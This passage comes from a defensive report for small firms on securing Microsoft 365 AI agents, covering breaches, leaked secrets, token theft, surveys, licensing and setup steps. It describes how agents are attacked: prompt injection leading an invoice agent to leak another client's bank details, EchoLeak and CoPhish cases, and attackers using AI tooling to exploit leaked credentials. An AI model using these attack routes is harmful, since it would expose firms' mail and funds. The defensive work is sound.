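Huntress advised every organisation with the application to disable it, but that might not have kept the attackers out. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) explains that the attackers had changed application credentials in some tenants, which could let them return after the customer disconnected ConnectWise. An IT provider would also have had to check other applications for new secrets and remove any it found.

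The sign-in logs could reveal the attack, because the backup product normally connected from Microsoft's own cloud and the attackers used an outside hosting company. But a firm on the free edition of Entra ID had only until about 22 October to save its records of the 15 October sign-ins.

Some providers reacted much faster. In *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026), the co-founder of Progressive Computing, a provider in Yonkers, New York, says he checked his customers after he heard about the breach on 16 October. Within several hours, his team found that the attackers had affected none of them. One customer had a SkyKick product, but it was a different application and was already disabled.

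The accountancy could ask its own provider whether it could do the same. The provider would need a list of the outside applications in each customer's tenant and the permissions each one holds. An unattended AI agent from a vendor belongs on that list because it can use the same kind of application permission as a backup product. The agent may need much less access than a backup product, which has to read everything it copies. Narrow permissions would limit a stolen agent credential to the invoice mailbox and site.

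### Leaked application secrets, November 2026

Attackers can sometimes obtain an application's secret without breaking into a vendor, because a developer has published it by mistake. On 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for secrets belonging to OAuth applications. The attackers used these secrets to take over the applications, and their AI agents then took further actions inside the affected organisations.

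*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that, from 28 October, Microsoft saw sign-ins from one internet address to several organisations' tenants, using leaked application credentials that still worked. In one case, the attackers stole credentials and data from Azure storage and from Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing passwords and keys. They also misused the victim's Azure AI services.

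The security company Todyl had seen a campaign from the same address. Jones (2026) reported in *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* that the campaign reached organisations in various sectors through their IT providers. A secret in an IT provider's code can therefore expose a small firm, even if nobody at the firm writes code.

By 25 November, Microsoft had linked ARTEX to at least six groups. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) says the groups used it to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. People have also searched public code for secrets for years, and a simple program can do it. The AI agents may mainly reduce the time between finding a secret and using it, which leaves a firm less time to cancel a leaked one.

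Suppose a freelance developer built an invoice tool for the accountancy two years ago, stored its secret in the code and later published the code as a sample of her work. The firm has stopped using the tool, but the secret still works. An attacker could sign in as the tool and use its permission to read every mailbox.

The IT provider can reduce this risk before a leak by deleting unused applications, removing old secrets, setting early expiry dates for new ones and using managed identities for software that runs in Azure. For an application registered in the firm's own tenant, a Conditional Access policy can also block sign-ins from unfamiliar networks, though this requires an extra licence. Such a policy would have blocked a stolen secret used from the attackers' address.

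Narrow permissions have stopped part of at least one recent attack. In May, Microsoft (2026) described how a group called Storm-2949 took over employees' accounts and then tried to add a credential to a service principal so it could return later without those accounts. The attempt failed because the group lacked the necessary permissions, but it went on to compromise three more accounts and steal files from cloud storage.

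### Which controls would have helped

Published cases over-represent larger firms. Vercel and the customers of Salesforce have security teams and lawyers, and journalists report on them. A 20-person accountancy may never learn that someone copied its mail, and if it does, it may tell only its clients and its insurer. Researchers also study the products in which a flaw would affect the most people. Few published cases therefore show what happens when a small firm gives its own agent too much access.

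Stolen credentials may also matter less, compared with prompt injection, than the published breaches suggest. Investigators can recognise the use of stolen tokens from an unfamiliar IP address across hundreds of customers. If prompt injection makes an agent put the wrong client's bank details in a single draft, the result may look like an employee's mistake.

The table shows whether each of four controls could have helped in each case. It assumes the attacker already had the account, token or secret described, and the firm had set up the control before the attack. "Limit" means the control would have reduced what the attacker could reach, and "reveal" means it could have shown the firm what had happened. "Reported" marks entries based directly on a published account of the case. The rest are inferences from how the controls work.

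The "do nothing" entries for Drift and ConnectWise under consent limits assume that the firm would have approved the product anyway. Drift's reported limit applies to the Google mailboxes, and the same effect in Salesforce is an inference. The Conditional Access column includes Google's Context-Aware Access, which might have restricted the stolen Vercel token if an administrator had applied it to outside apps. The column doesn't cover attacks on employees' own sessions, such as the campaign at 79 organisations that Markovic (2026) reported in October in *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed*.

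| Case | Consent limits | Narrow permissions | Conditional Access | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Do nothing | Limit | Do nothing | Reveal |
| CoPhish against an employee | Prevent (reported) | Limit | Do nothing | Reveal (reported) |
| CoPhish against an administrator | Do nothing (reported) | Limit | Do nothing | Reveal (reported) |
| Copilot and confidential email | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Reveal |
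| Agent ID Administrator flaw | Do nothing | Limit (reported) | Do nothing | Reveal (reported) |
| Salesloft Drift | Do nothing | Limit (reported) | Do nothing | Reveal (reported) |
| Vercel | Prevent | Limit | Do nothing in most setups | Reveal |
| ConnectWise | Do nothing | Limit, but only slightly for a backup product | Do nothing | Reveal (reported) |
| Leaked secret, firm's own application | Do nothing | Limit | Prevent, with a network rule | Reveal (reported) |
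| Leaked secret, IT provider's application | Do nothing | Limit | Do nothing | Reveal (reported) |

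## Surveys and monitoring data on small firms

Nobody knows how many small firms use AI agents. Most published breaches involve larger companies, and the official surveys that include small firms mostly cover AI in general. The best official estimate implies that about 1% of UK businesses with at least five employees used agents in early 2025, a year before Microsoft launched Agent 365.

### How many small firms use agents

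For *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 private businesses between February and May 2025. Interviewers asked which kinds of AI each business was using, including in pilots. In total, 16% used AI, and 7% of those used "agentic AI", or about 1% of all businesses surveyed.

The sample contained only 59 users of agentic AI, too few to break down reliably by firm size. The answers also depended on people recognising the term. In longer interviews with 100 of the businesses, few people had heard of agentic AI and very few could define it. An office manager whose firm used a meeting-notes agent might well have said that it did not use agentic AI.

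Newer surveys show more use of AI but don't count agents separately. ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found that 28% of businesses with up to nine employees used AI in June 2026. Among businesses with at least 10 employees, 35% used AI and 18% used large language models. Office agents generally run on such models, so 18% is a rough upper limit on the share of these firms that knew they used an agent. That share is probably much lower, because the 18% includes firms that only use chatbots.

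The U.S. Census Bureau asks employers whether they used AI "in any business function" in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers answers from December 2025 to May 2026. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same survey up to August and shows a similar pattern, with AI use ranging from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

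| Government survey | Firms covered | AI use in the smallest firms | AI use in the largest firms | Agent use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, February to May 2025 | UK, at least 5 employees | 14% (5 to 9 employees) | 36% | About 1% of all firms, no split by size |
| ONS, June 2026 | UK, all sizes | 28% (0 to 9 employees) | 49% (250 or more) | No figure |
| U.S. Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | US employers | Under 20% (4 or fewer employees) | 37% (250 or more) | No figure |

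Employees may use AI without their firm's knowledge. The ONS found that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it. Part of this gap comes from people who use AI only for their studies.

The American figures show a smaller gap and cover only AI use at work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. The paper concludes that workers sometimes use AI before their firm has formally adopted it.

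DSIT interviewed the person responsible for technology at each business and acknowledges that its results therefore don't cover "shadow AI", the tools employees use without approval. If a trainee at the accountancy connected a free AI tool to her work account, the office manager and the IT provider might not know about it and so wouldn't report it.

### How many have the controls

The best official figures on controls are also British. They come from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which the research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. In the table, micro means fewer than 10 employees, small means 10 to 49, medium means 50 to 249 and large means 250 or more, so the 20-person accountancy counts as small.

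| Control | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two-factor authentication | 43% | About 60% (estimate) | 79% | 90% |
| Formal policy covering cyber security | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Formal review of immediate suppliers' security | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Outside cyber security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Review of apps connected to work accounts | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
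| Written rules for AI | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Two-factor authentication is the most common form of multifactor authentication. The estimate for small businesses is a rough calculation from the overall figure of 47%. It assumes that small businesses make up about a sixth of the total, which fits the survey's other results. The estimate could be off by five percentage points or more.

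Even the reported percentages probably overstate how many firms are well protected, because the survey counted any requirement for two-factor authentication on a firm's network or on applications its staff use. A firm that required a code for payroll but not for email could answer yes. The missing protection on email would matter more if an agent had access to it.

The person answering the survey may not know the details. In small businesses, the respondent was most often a general office manager, and very few of these businesses had anyone in an IT role looking after cyber security. Across all businesses, 22% of respondents didn't know whether their firm had cyber insurance, although they were the people most responsible for its cyber security.

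There appears to be no representative figure for how many small firms review the apps connected to their Microsoft 365 or Google accounts. The supplier figure is the closest substitute, but it doesn't measure app reviews. The accountancy could check its payroll company's security every year without ever looking at the list of apps its staff have connected.

A review also doesn't always change what a firm buys. One medium-sized retail or wholesale business told DSIT's researchers that it had adopted a new customer database even though an employee had pointed out beforehand that the database didn't support multifactor authentication.

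DSIT asked businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI whether they had "cyber security practices or processes" to manage its risks. Of these businesses, 24% did, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans to. The 24% is about 7% of all businesses. The share with written rules may be lower, because an unwritten habit could count as a practice.

*SMBs adopt AI faster than they secure it, Sage says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study that IDC carried out for Sage, which sells accounting software. The study found that 84% of micro businesses were unprepared for AI-related threats or only starting to prepare, and that 44% had no specific security measures for AI applications.

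### Policies that exist but don't work

Monitoring companies can see settings that an office manager might describe wrongly. Huntress' *Railway. LSHIY. Different Auth Flows, but the Same Lesson We Keep Skipping* reports that 60% of the more than 12,000 tenants the company checked lacked more than half of its recommended controls. Huntress chose the controls and sells a service that puts them in place, so this figure doesn't show that 60% of firms lacked basic protection.

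*No (Bad) CAP* reports that attackers made more than 81 million login attempts against Huntress customers between 12 and 26 June 2026 and took over at least 78 accounts. The attackers used an old sign-in method that sends a username and password directly to Microsoft and usually doesn't trigger a request for a second factor.

Of the 78 accounts, 55 belonged to organisations with active Conditional Access policies that required multifactor authentication. Some policies covered only certain applications or groups of users. Others exempted trusted locations, and the attackers' IP address appeared to be in the United States. Two were still in report-only mode. One organisation's "Block Azure CLI" policy failed to block the Microsoft command-line tool that the attackers used to sign in.

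These 78 accounts show why the accountancy's baseline policy should cover all users and all resources, and why somebody has to switch it on after testing. Huntress did not count the accounts that such policies had protected, so its data can't be used to estimate how often the policies fail.

### The stolen sessions of July to September 2026

A later campaign got past multifactor authentication even where the authentication worked properly. The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026) describes Huntress's findings for 14 July to 22 September.

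The attackers used fake sign-in pages that passed everything the victim typed to Microsoft's real page. The victim completed multifactor authentication as usual, and the attackers kept the session token that Microsoft then issued, which let them use the account without authenticating again. They obtained other tokens by tricking people into entering a code on Microsoft's own sign-in page.

Markovic reports 497 successful sign-ins and more than 200,000 failed attempts. The success rate was therefore:

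*497 ÷ (497 + 200,000) ≈ 0.25%*

At most about one in 400 attempts succeeded, since more than 200,000 failed. The 497 sign-ins involved 97 accounts, an average of about five each.

The low success rate does not mean that someone whose session has been stolen is at low risk, because an attacker can try the same expired token many times and each attempt counts as another failure. Estimating a victim's risk would require knowing how many different people's tokens the attackers had, which the published figures don't include.

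The attackers were after email and payroll payments, not AI agents. In one case, they used a stolen mailbox to send an outside accountant a message about payroll, then hid the accountant's replies from the mailbox's owner. The accountancy could receive such a message from a real client's address, and little about the sender would indicate fraud to its invoice agent or to the employee checking the draft.

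Stolen sessions matter for agent security because many agents act with the access of a signed-in employee. An attacker who took over an office manager's session might be able to ask her agent to find every document containing bank details.

If an attacker takes over an employee's account, an agent that can reach only what she can would speed up the attacker's work more than it would widen their access, since they can already search her files directly. Microsoft (2026) described intrusions in September in which attackers added their own sign-in methods to accounts, followed by heavy use of Microsoft Graph. The agent would give the attacker more access if it used the credentials of a colleague with wider permissions, as some Copilot Studio connectors do.

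Attackers who stole her session wouldn't get the token of an agent that works under its own identity, but if she built the agent, they might be able to change its instructions.

The accountancy would have little time to react. In two cases Markovic describes, the attackers used the stolen session 12 and four minutes after the victim signed in or reached the multifactor prompt. Resetting the manager's password might not remove the attackers. Across the campaign, they registered at least 48 fake computers in victims' directories. In 19 organisations, someone removed the victim's sign-in methods and added a new one within three hours of the first hostile sign-in.

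The IT provider would therefore have to delete unfamiliar devices and sign-in methods as well as revoke the manager's sessions. Otherwise, the attackers could sign in again and regain access to any agent that works for her.

### What a count of 50 million agents can't show

Microsoft counted more than 50 million registered agents worldwide in November 2026, and one large company can register thousands. DSIT's official estimate of 1% is a share of businesses in one country 18 months earlier, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

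Microsoft did not publish the number of organisations behind the total of 50 million or break the total down by firm size, so it is unclear how many of the 50 million, if any, belonged to small firms.

Agent 365 also registers agents from connected platforms automatically, without anyone having to decide that they are useful, so an abandoned test could appear beside an agent that answers clients every day. Microsoft describes the total as registrations since May, so it may include agents that firms have since deleted.

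The count can also miss agents, such as those on employees' own computers or in an AI service that a trainee connects to her account. Firms that don't pay for Agent 365 are probably underrepresented. The count shows that Microsoft's larger customers have many agents to manage, but it can't be used to estimate how many 20-person firms have any.

### Who pays for the figures and who is missing

Security vendors run many of the surveys on small businesses, and they benefit when the results worry firms. The answers can still be true, but vendors choose the questions and the headline results. They may also define small businesses broadly. The security software vendor ESET (2026) surveyed 4,400 decision-makers at organisations with 25 to 1,000 endpoints (computers and other connected devices), so the accountancy might be too small to qualify.

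Surveys with no vendor involved can have the same problem. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey* (2026), produced with the US government's cybersecurity agency, concluded that AI adoption had outpaced governance. According to SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs*, the survey's 1,000 respondents came from businesses with two to 1,000 employees, so an average across them is a poor guide to a firm of 20.

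DSIT uses random sampling for its breaches survey and includes micro businesses, which some other cyber surveys leave out. This makes it a better guide to ordinary firms, though it still relies on what respondents know. In the past year, 46% of small businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 69% of large ones. DSIT suggests that smaller firms may be worse at noticing attacks, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean they are safer.

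The US Census survey is much larger, but only about 10% of the businesses it contacted responded during the period that Bonney and colleagues studied. If firms interested in the technology were more likely to respond, the results would overstate AI use.

Question wording can affect survey results even more. ONS cites a survey of senior executives in which 71% of UK firms used AI, about twice its own figure for firms with at least 10 employees. ONS attributes such differences partly to whether a survey asks about specific uses or any use across the company.

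Monitoring avoids some of these problems because it records sign-ins and settings directly, but it covers only monitored firms. The 79 organisations Huntress identified in the summer campaign are therefore a minimum count of victims. Dividing that count by the number of Huntress customers would not give the risk for an unmonitored accountancy firm, because the customers may differ from other firms. They have paid for security help, so they may be better protected than average, or they may have bought it because they had already been attacked.

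## Licence terms, official baselines and a working configuration

A firm on the cheapest Microsoft 365 plan can turn off user consent, limit an agent to one mailbox and one site, and disable the agent in an emergency. Conditional Access costs extra, and applying it to agents costs more still.

### What each plan includes

According to a Microsoft licensing FAQ from August 2026, every customer with a Microsoft cloud subscription gets some Agent 365 functions: agent identities, a registry of the tenant's agents, basic usage figures, and controls for approving, blocking and deleting agents. Conditional Access, data loss prevention and threat detection for agents require an Agent 365 licence.

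The table adds US list prices, which Microsoft (2026) updated on 1 July. Existing customers keep their old price until they renew. The rows on Entra ID, staff sign-in, logs and ordinary data loss prevention describe the plans as they stood in 2025. The last column includes two security add-ons, Defender Suite and Purview Suite, because Microsoft says small firms need them to use Agent 365's functions.

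| | Business Basic | Business Standard | Business Premium | Premium with Agent 365 and both add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per user per month | $7 | $14 | $22 | $52 |
| Entra ID edition | Free | Free | P1 | P2 |
| Consent settings and narrow permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent identities, registry and blocking by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional Access for staff | No | No | Yes | Yes |
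| Conditional Access for agents | No | No | No | Yes |
| Entra sign-in logs | 7 days | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Purview audit records | 180 days | 180 days | 180 days | Up to a year |
| Data loss prevention for email and files | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data loss prevention and threat detection for agents | No | No | No | Yes |

Standard costs twice as much as Basic, mainly because it includes the desktop versions of Word, Excel and the other Office programs, but it gives the firm no extra control over agents. A firm on Standard can add Entra ID P1 for $7 to get Conditional Access for its staff, but the total of $21 is only a dollar less than Premium, which also manages and protects the firm's computers. Charities pay much less, for example $5.50 for Premium.

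Firms on Basic, Standard or Premium may also have an AI assistant they never chose to buy. In summer 2026, Microsoft began adding inbox and calendar awareness to Copilot Chat in all three plans, so an office manager who believes that no AI reads the firm's mail may want to check.

### Where Microsoft's lists are unclear

Microsoft's August FAQ includes audit logs and eDiscovery for agent activity in both the free list and the paid list, as did its June version. Microsoft may mean that ordinary audit records are free and some further functions cost extra, but it doesn't explain the overlap. The accountancy can find out by having its agent open a test file and searching for the record in Purview a day later. If the record is there, the firm doesn't need Agent 365 to get it.

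The free list also includes finding AI on employees' computers and blocking unapproved agents there. But the same FAQ says Defender can't detect local agents without one of the higher security plans. Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) reports that this detection requires Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, which Business Premium does not include. "Included" may therefore mean only that Microsoft doesn't charge for the Agent 365 part.

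Digital Matters also reports that Microsoft has made more agent usage figures available without Agent 365, on "qualifying" subscriptions that it does not list. A firm has to check its own admin centre to see whether its subscription qualifies.

Directions on Microsoft, a company that analyses Microsoft's products, pointed out in *Agent 365* in July that features for governing agents existed before Agent 365 and are still available outside it. The controls that matter most to the accountancy, which are consent settings, Exchange roles and permissions for a single SharePoint site, all work without Agent 365.

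### What a small firm must have before it buys Agent 365

Microsoft launched Agent 365 in May without requiring customers to have any particular plan. Licensing School's *Agent 365 updated prerequisites* (2026) reports that small firms needed Business Premium from 1 June, and that Microsoft added more options for large companies and schools on 15 June.

*Licensing Agent Id*, which shows changes to Microsoft's documentation, records another change in August, when Microsoft removed the option to combine Agent 365 with a separate Entra licence, such as P1 for Conditional Access. A firm on Business Standard therefore can't get policies for agents by adding Entra ID P1, although older buying guides may say it can.

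The add-ons' status is less certain. A June copy of the Product Terms, Microsoft's contract terms, and the July schools edition of Microsoft's document *Agent 365* both list Business Premium as a prerequisite, but neither mentions the small-business versions of the add-ons. The FAQ says these "are not formal prerequisites" but that small firms need them to make Agent 365 work. It adds that the customer's agreement prevails if it conflicts with the FAQ.

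A firm could therefore buy Agent 365 correctly and still find that some functions don't work. It may not see a warning on the purchase screen. In *New licensing prerequisites for Agent 365*, Asböck found that the admin centre didn't yet show the June requirements.

Microsoft sells the Defender and Purview add-ons for Business Premium at $10 each per user per month, or $15 for both. The Defender add-on includes Entra ID P2 and Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, according to Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Business Premium now offers cheaper enterprise-grade protection to SMBs*. Entra ID P2 alone also costs $10, so a Premium customer who wants it is better off buying the add-on. *Licensing Conditional Access* states that a firm needs P2 for policies that respond to risk. The Purview add-on includes wider data loss prevention and longer audit records, according to Microsoft.

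A firm that only wants to block unapproved agents might manage without either add-on. Premium already includes Entra ID P1, and according to the current documentation, applying Conditional Access to agents requires only an Agent 365 licence. But the FAQ's broad warning makes this uncertain, so the firm should test the policy during a free trial before paying for the add-ons.

Microsoft has changed these terms often enough that a firm should check them again on the day it buys. Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026), dated 2 December, lists no new change to Agent 365 but reports that Microsoft now sells Copilot to firms without another Microsoft 365 plan. Copilot doesn't include the paid agent controls.

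### Who needs an Agent 365 licence

Microsoft charges for people, not agents, and one person's licence covers any number of agents. The August FAQ requires licences for two groups:

- people who let an agent act with their own access
- the owner, sponsor or manager of an agent that has its own access

Microsoft recommends licences for many more people, including everyone who interacts with agents and everyone who has Microsoft 365 Copilot.

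The accountancy's invoice agent runs before anyone arrives and uses its own access. Under the rule above, only its sponsor and owner would need licences, and one person could be both. But another answer in the same FAQ requires a licence for anyone who interacts with an agent that uses the paid functions, which might include the employees who check the invoice agent's drafts. On a cautious reading, the accountancy would need five licences, one for the sponsor and four for the people who use the agent or check its work.

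Some people who build agents now need a licence they did not need before. In March, Microsoft (2026) told customers that administrators and agent creators needed a licence only if they also used agents. But the August rule covers sponsors of agents with their own access, and the creator of a Copilot Studio agent automatically becomes its sponsor.

The same rule can apply to the IT provider. If one of its technicians is the agent's technical owner, that technician's account in the tenant also needs a licence, which administrator accounts often lack.

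Microsoft enforces these rules by contract, so the paid functions may keep working for people without a licence even when the terms don't allow it. The rules are harder to apply to a policy that blocks every unapproved agent, because it could block an unlicensed trainee's agent. Microsoft concedes that its guidance is difficult to apply because customers can't easily see who uses which agent. The accountancy should ask its licence seller about this policy and keep a written copy of the answer.

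Two free reports can help the firm count the people who use or own agents. In the Microsoft 365 admin centre, Reports > Usage shows how many people used agents in Copilot over the past 30 days, and Agents > All agents lists the owner of each agent in the registry. The firm needs both because the sponsor of an unattended agent may never open Copilot, and so may be missing from the usage report.

### What the accountancy would pay

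Agent 365 costs $75 a month for five people and $300 a month for all 20 employees. The required plan and the add-ons can cost more than Agent 365.

| Choice for 20 employees | Plans | Agent 365 | Both add-ons | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on Basic | $140 | $0 | $0 | $140 |
| Everyone on Premium | $440 | $0 | $0 | $440 |
| Five on Premium with Agent 365, 15 on Basic with Entra ID P1 | $320 | $75 | $75 | $470 |
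| Everyone on Premium, five with Agent 365 | $440 | $75 | $75 | $590 |
| Everyone on Premium with Agent 365 | $440 | $300 | $300 | $1,040 |

The third row includes Entra ID P1 for the 15 people who don't have Agent 365, because they would lose the protection of security defaults. Omitting P1 would save $105 a month, but those people could end up signing in with only a password.

The third choice costs $330 a month more than putting everyone on Basic. Agent 365 accounts for less than a quarter of that difference. If the firm licensed only the sponsor, who was also the owner, the total would be $318, but the people who check the drafts might need licences too.

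Moving everyone to Premium without Agent 365 costs an extra $300. This protects the sign-ins and computers of all 20 people, and the staff policies also apply to agents that work on an employee's behalf. It is probably the better use of the money for a firm with one narrowly limited agent.

The totals exclude tax and the cost of running the agent. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*, reports that usage-based billing has been on by default for new purchases of Copilot's small-business version since 2 November, so long or complex agent work can add to the bill. A desktop agent on a Cloud PC costs $0.40 an hour, or about $70 a month for eight hours a day over 22 working days. A spending limit also helps security, because an attacker who misuses an agent could run up charges.

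### What official baselines require

A baseline is a list of settings that a firm can compare with its own. Official baselines are stricter on consent than Microsoft's defaults, but most date from before businesses had agent identities.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes a baseline for Microsoft 365. Federal civilian agencies must follow its mandatory rules, and any firm can use them. CISA also offers ScubaGear, a free tool that checks a tenant against the baseline. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes a benchmark with two levels. Level 1 contains basic settings, and Level 2 contains stricter ones that may disrupt work.

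Cyber Essentials is a British certification scheme that many small firms use to show clients that they have basic protections. In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of AI agents and asked for comments until April.

| | CISA, 2025 | CIS benchmark, 2025 | Cyber Essentials, April 2026 | NIST concept paper, February 2026 |
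|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Only administrators may approve or register applications | User consent off at Level 2, approval workflow on at Level 1 | No specific rule | Asks how people should delegate authority to agents |
| Sign-in | Multifactor authentication for all, preferably phishing-resistant | Multifactor authentication for all | Multifactor authentication for cloud services | Considers which standards agents could use |
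| Logs | Keep audit logs and send security logs to a monitoring team | Turn on audit logging | No specific rule | Asks how to record what agents do and why |
| Agents | No rules for agent identities | No rules for agent identities | No specific rule | The main subject, but without settings to apply |

CISA and CIS both support turning off user consent. CIS puts this at Level 2, so a provider that promises only Level 1 may leave user consent on.

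A provider could easily miss that CISA's rule on registering applications does not cover agent blueprints. A separate setting controls who can create them, so a tenant that met the 2025 baseline could still let every trainee create one.

Some older rules limit agents indirectly. CISA requires a data policy for connectors in the Power Platform's default environment, where employees often build their first Copilot Studio agents.

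The sign-in rules protect people's accounts, so they would not have stopped the attackers in the ConnectWise breach, who signed in as an application. A firm that has given an unattended agent access to every mailbox can still pass Cyber Essentials, because the assessment doesn't cover application permissions.

The scheme's multifactor authentication rule is also hard to apply to an agent with its own user account. Since April 2026, a firm fails the assessment if it doesn't use multifactor authentication on a cloud service that offers it. An agent's user account has no password and can't complete an ordinary second step. The accountancy should explain the account to its assessor before submitting its answers.

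CISA's logging rules are too demanding for most small firms. They follow a US government standard that requires 12 months of searchable logs and another 18 months in storage. A more realistic aim is to keep the logs the firm already gets and have someone respond to a few alerts.

Microsoft's *Zero Trust security recommendations for AI* is more useful on agents, although it comes from the vendor and several of its checks require paid products. It recommends giving each agent both an owner and a sponsor, and deleting agents that the firm has disabled. One check searches 30 days of sign-in records for evidence that each agent requires its users to sign in. The free edition of Entra ID doesn't keep records that long, so the check can miss an agent that people use once a month.

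Microsoft also advises having at least one person in every AI administrator role. A small firm should ignore this, because each person with a powerful role gives attackers another account to target. The accountancy can do without an Agent ID Administrator, but it needs to know who would deal with a misbehaving agent.

### How an IT provider should get access

The provider has an administrator account in the accountancy's tenant. If several technicians share it, the logs can't show which of them approved an agent. The account also has no end date, so a technician who leaves the provider may still be able to use it.

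Microsoft's alternative is called granular delegated admin privileges, or GDAP. As of 2025, it worked as follows:

1. The provider requests particular Entra roles for a period of one day to two years.
2. An administrator at the client approves the request.
3. The provider assigns the roles to groups of its technicians.
4. The technicians sign in with accounts in the provider's own tenant.

The client can see and end this relationship in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, under Settings > Partner relationships. The client should refuse a request for the Global Administrator role unless the provider can name a task that requires it. The table shows roles that would cover most of the work on the invoice agent.

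| Task | Role | How long the provider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyday application requests | Application Administrator or AI Administrator | Ongoing |
| Read sign-in logs | Reports Reader | Ongoing |
| Manage Conditional Access | Conditional Access Administrator | Ongoing, if the firm uses it |
| Limit the agent to one mailbox | Exchange Administrator | During setup |
| Approve the agent's Graph application permission | Privileged Role Administrator | During setup |

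The last role is especially powerful because its holder can give other people administrator roles. The provider could request it in a separate relationship that lasts one day.

GDAP limits what the provider's staff can access, but it doesn't cover the software they install. A backup or monitoring product has its own service principal and permissions, which remain after the GDAP relationship ends. When the accountancy changes providers, it therefore has to remove the product's access as well as end the relationship. A partner in the accountancy should also control an emergency administrator account, so that the accountancy can shut out the provider if attackers compromise it.

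Providers increasingly manage many clients from one screen. Members of Microsoft's reseller programme can do this with Microsoft 365 Lighthouse. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft released a public preview that lets providers decide which agents run in each client's tenant and who can use them. Tenant switching was already generally available, according to Digital Matters, but it requires a GDAP relationship with each client.

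Central management makes it more likely that someone will look at a small firm's agents, but an attacker who steals one technician's session could reach the agents of every client. The accountancy should ask whether its provider uses phishing-resistant sign-in, limits each technician to certain clients, and can list every change it made in the firm's tenant last month.

### An ordered configuration without Agent 365

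These steps work on all three business plans, except where step 4 mentions Premium.

1. List the firm's agents and connected applications, and note who uses each one.
2. Create an emergency administrator account that a partner controls.
3. Replace the provider's shared account with a GDAP relationship.
4. Require multifactor authentication through security defaults or, on Premium, Conditional Access.
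5. Turn off user consent and turn on the admin consent workflow.
6. Stop employees from registering applications and creating agent blueprints.
7. Remove connected applications that nobody needs.
8. Remove all-staff access from payroll, partners' papers and tax records.
9. Require sign-in for Copilot Studio agents and block unused connectors.
10. Check that Purview is recording activity.
11. Set up alerts for new consents and new credentials.
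12. Choose a sponsor for the invoice agent and someone to take over if the sponsor leaves.
13. Give the agent draft access to one mailbox and read access to one site.
14. Check Entra ID for broader permissions that the agent already holds.
15. Email the agent a harmless request for another client's document.
16. Have the manager and the provider practise disabling the agent.
17. Repeat steps 1 and 7 every three months.

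The order of some steps matters. If the firm removed old applications before it turned off consent, an employee could reconnect one in the meantime. Auditing has to be on before the agent starts, because Purview can't recover events it never recorded.

The agent registry isn't enough for step 1, because a meeting-notes service that an employee connected years ago may appear only among the enterprise applications in Entra ID. The provider should also ask staff which AI tools they use and make clear that nobody will get into trouble for answering.

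Step 15 can reveal a serious mistake, such as a draft containing the other client's bank details. A good result proves much less, because the same attack may fail many times before it works. Employees should therefore keep checking the drafts.

### Extra steps with Agent 365

A firm with Agent 365 should complete the first list before it starts this one.

1. Assign licences to sponsors, owners and everyone whose access an agent uses.
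2. If security defaults are still on, replace them with Conditional Access policies for all staff.
3. Create a report-only policy that blocks every agent identity except the approved ones.
4. Create a matching policy for agents' user accounts.
5. Create a policy that blocks agents at high risk.
6. Review the results after a month-end, then switch the policies on.
7. Turn on the policy that disables inactive agents.
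8. Apply data loss prevention to agents, starting with payroll files.
9. Send threat alerts about agents to the manager and the provider.
10. Delete agents that the firm has disabled and no longer needs.

Several of these functions were still in preview at the latest check, including those in steps 4, 5 and 7. The provider should test each one and write down how to reverse it. Step 8 also requires a test with ordinary invoices, because a rule that recognises bank details could stop the agent from reading documents it needs.

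If a new policy blocks the invoice agent by mistake, the provider should exclude that one agent and leave the policy on. Switching the policy off would also let in every other agent it blocks, and someone would have to remember to turn it on again.
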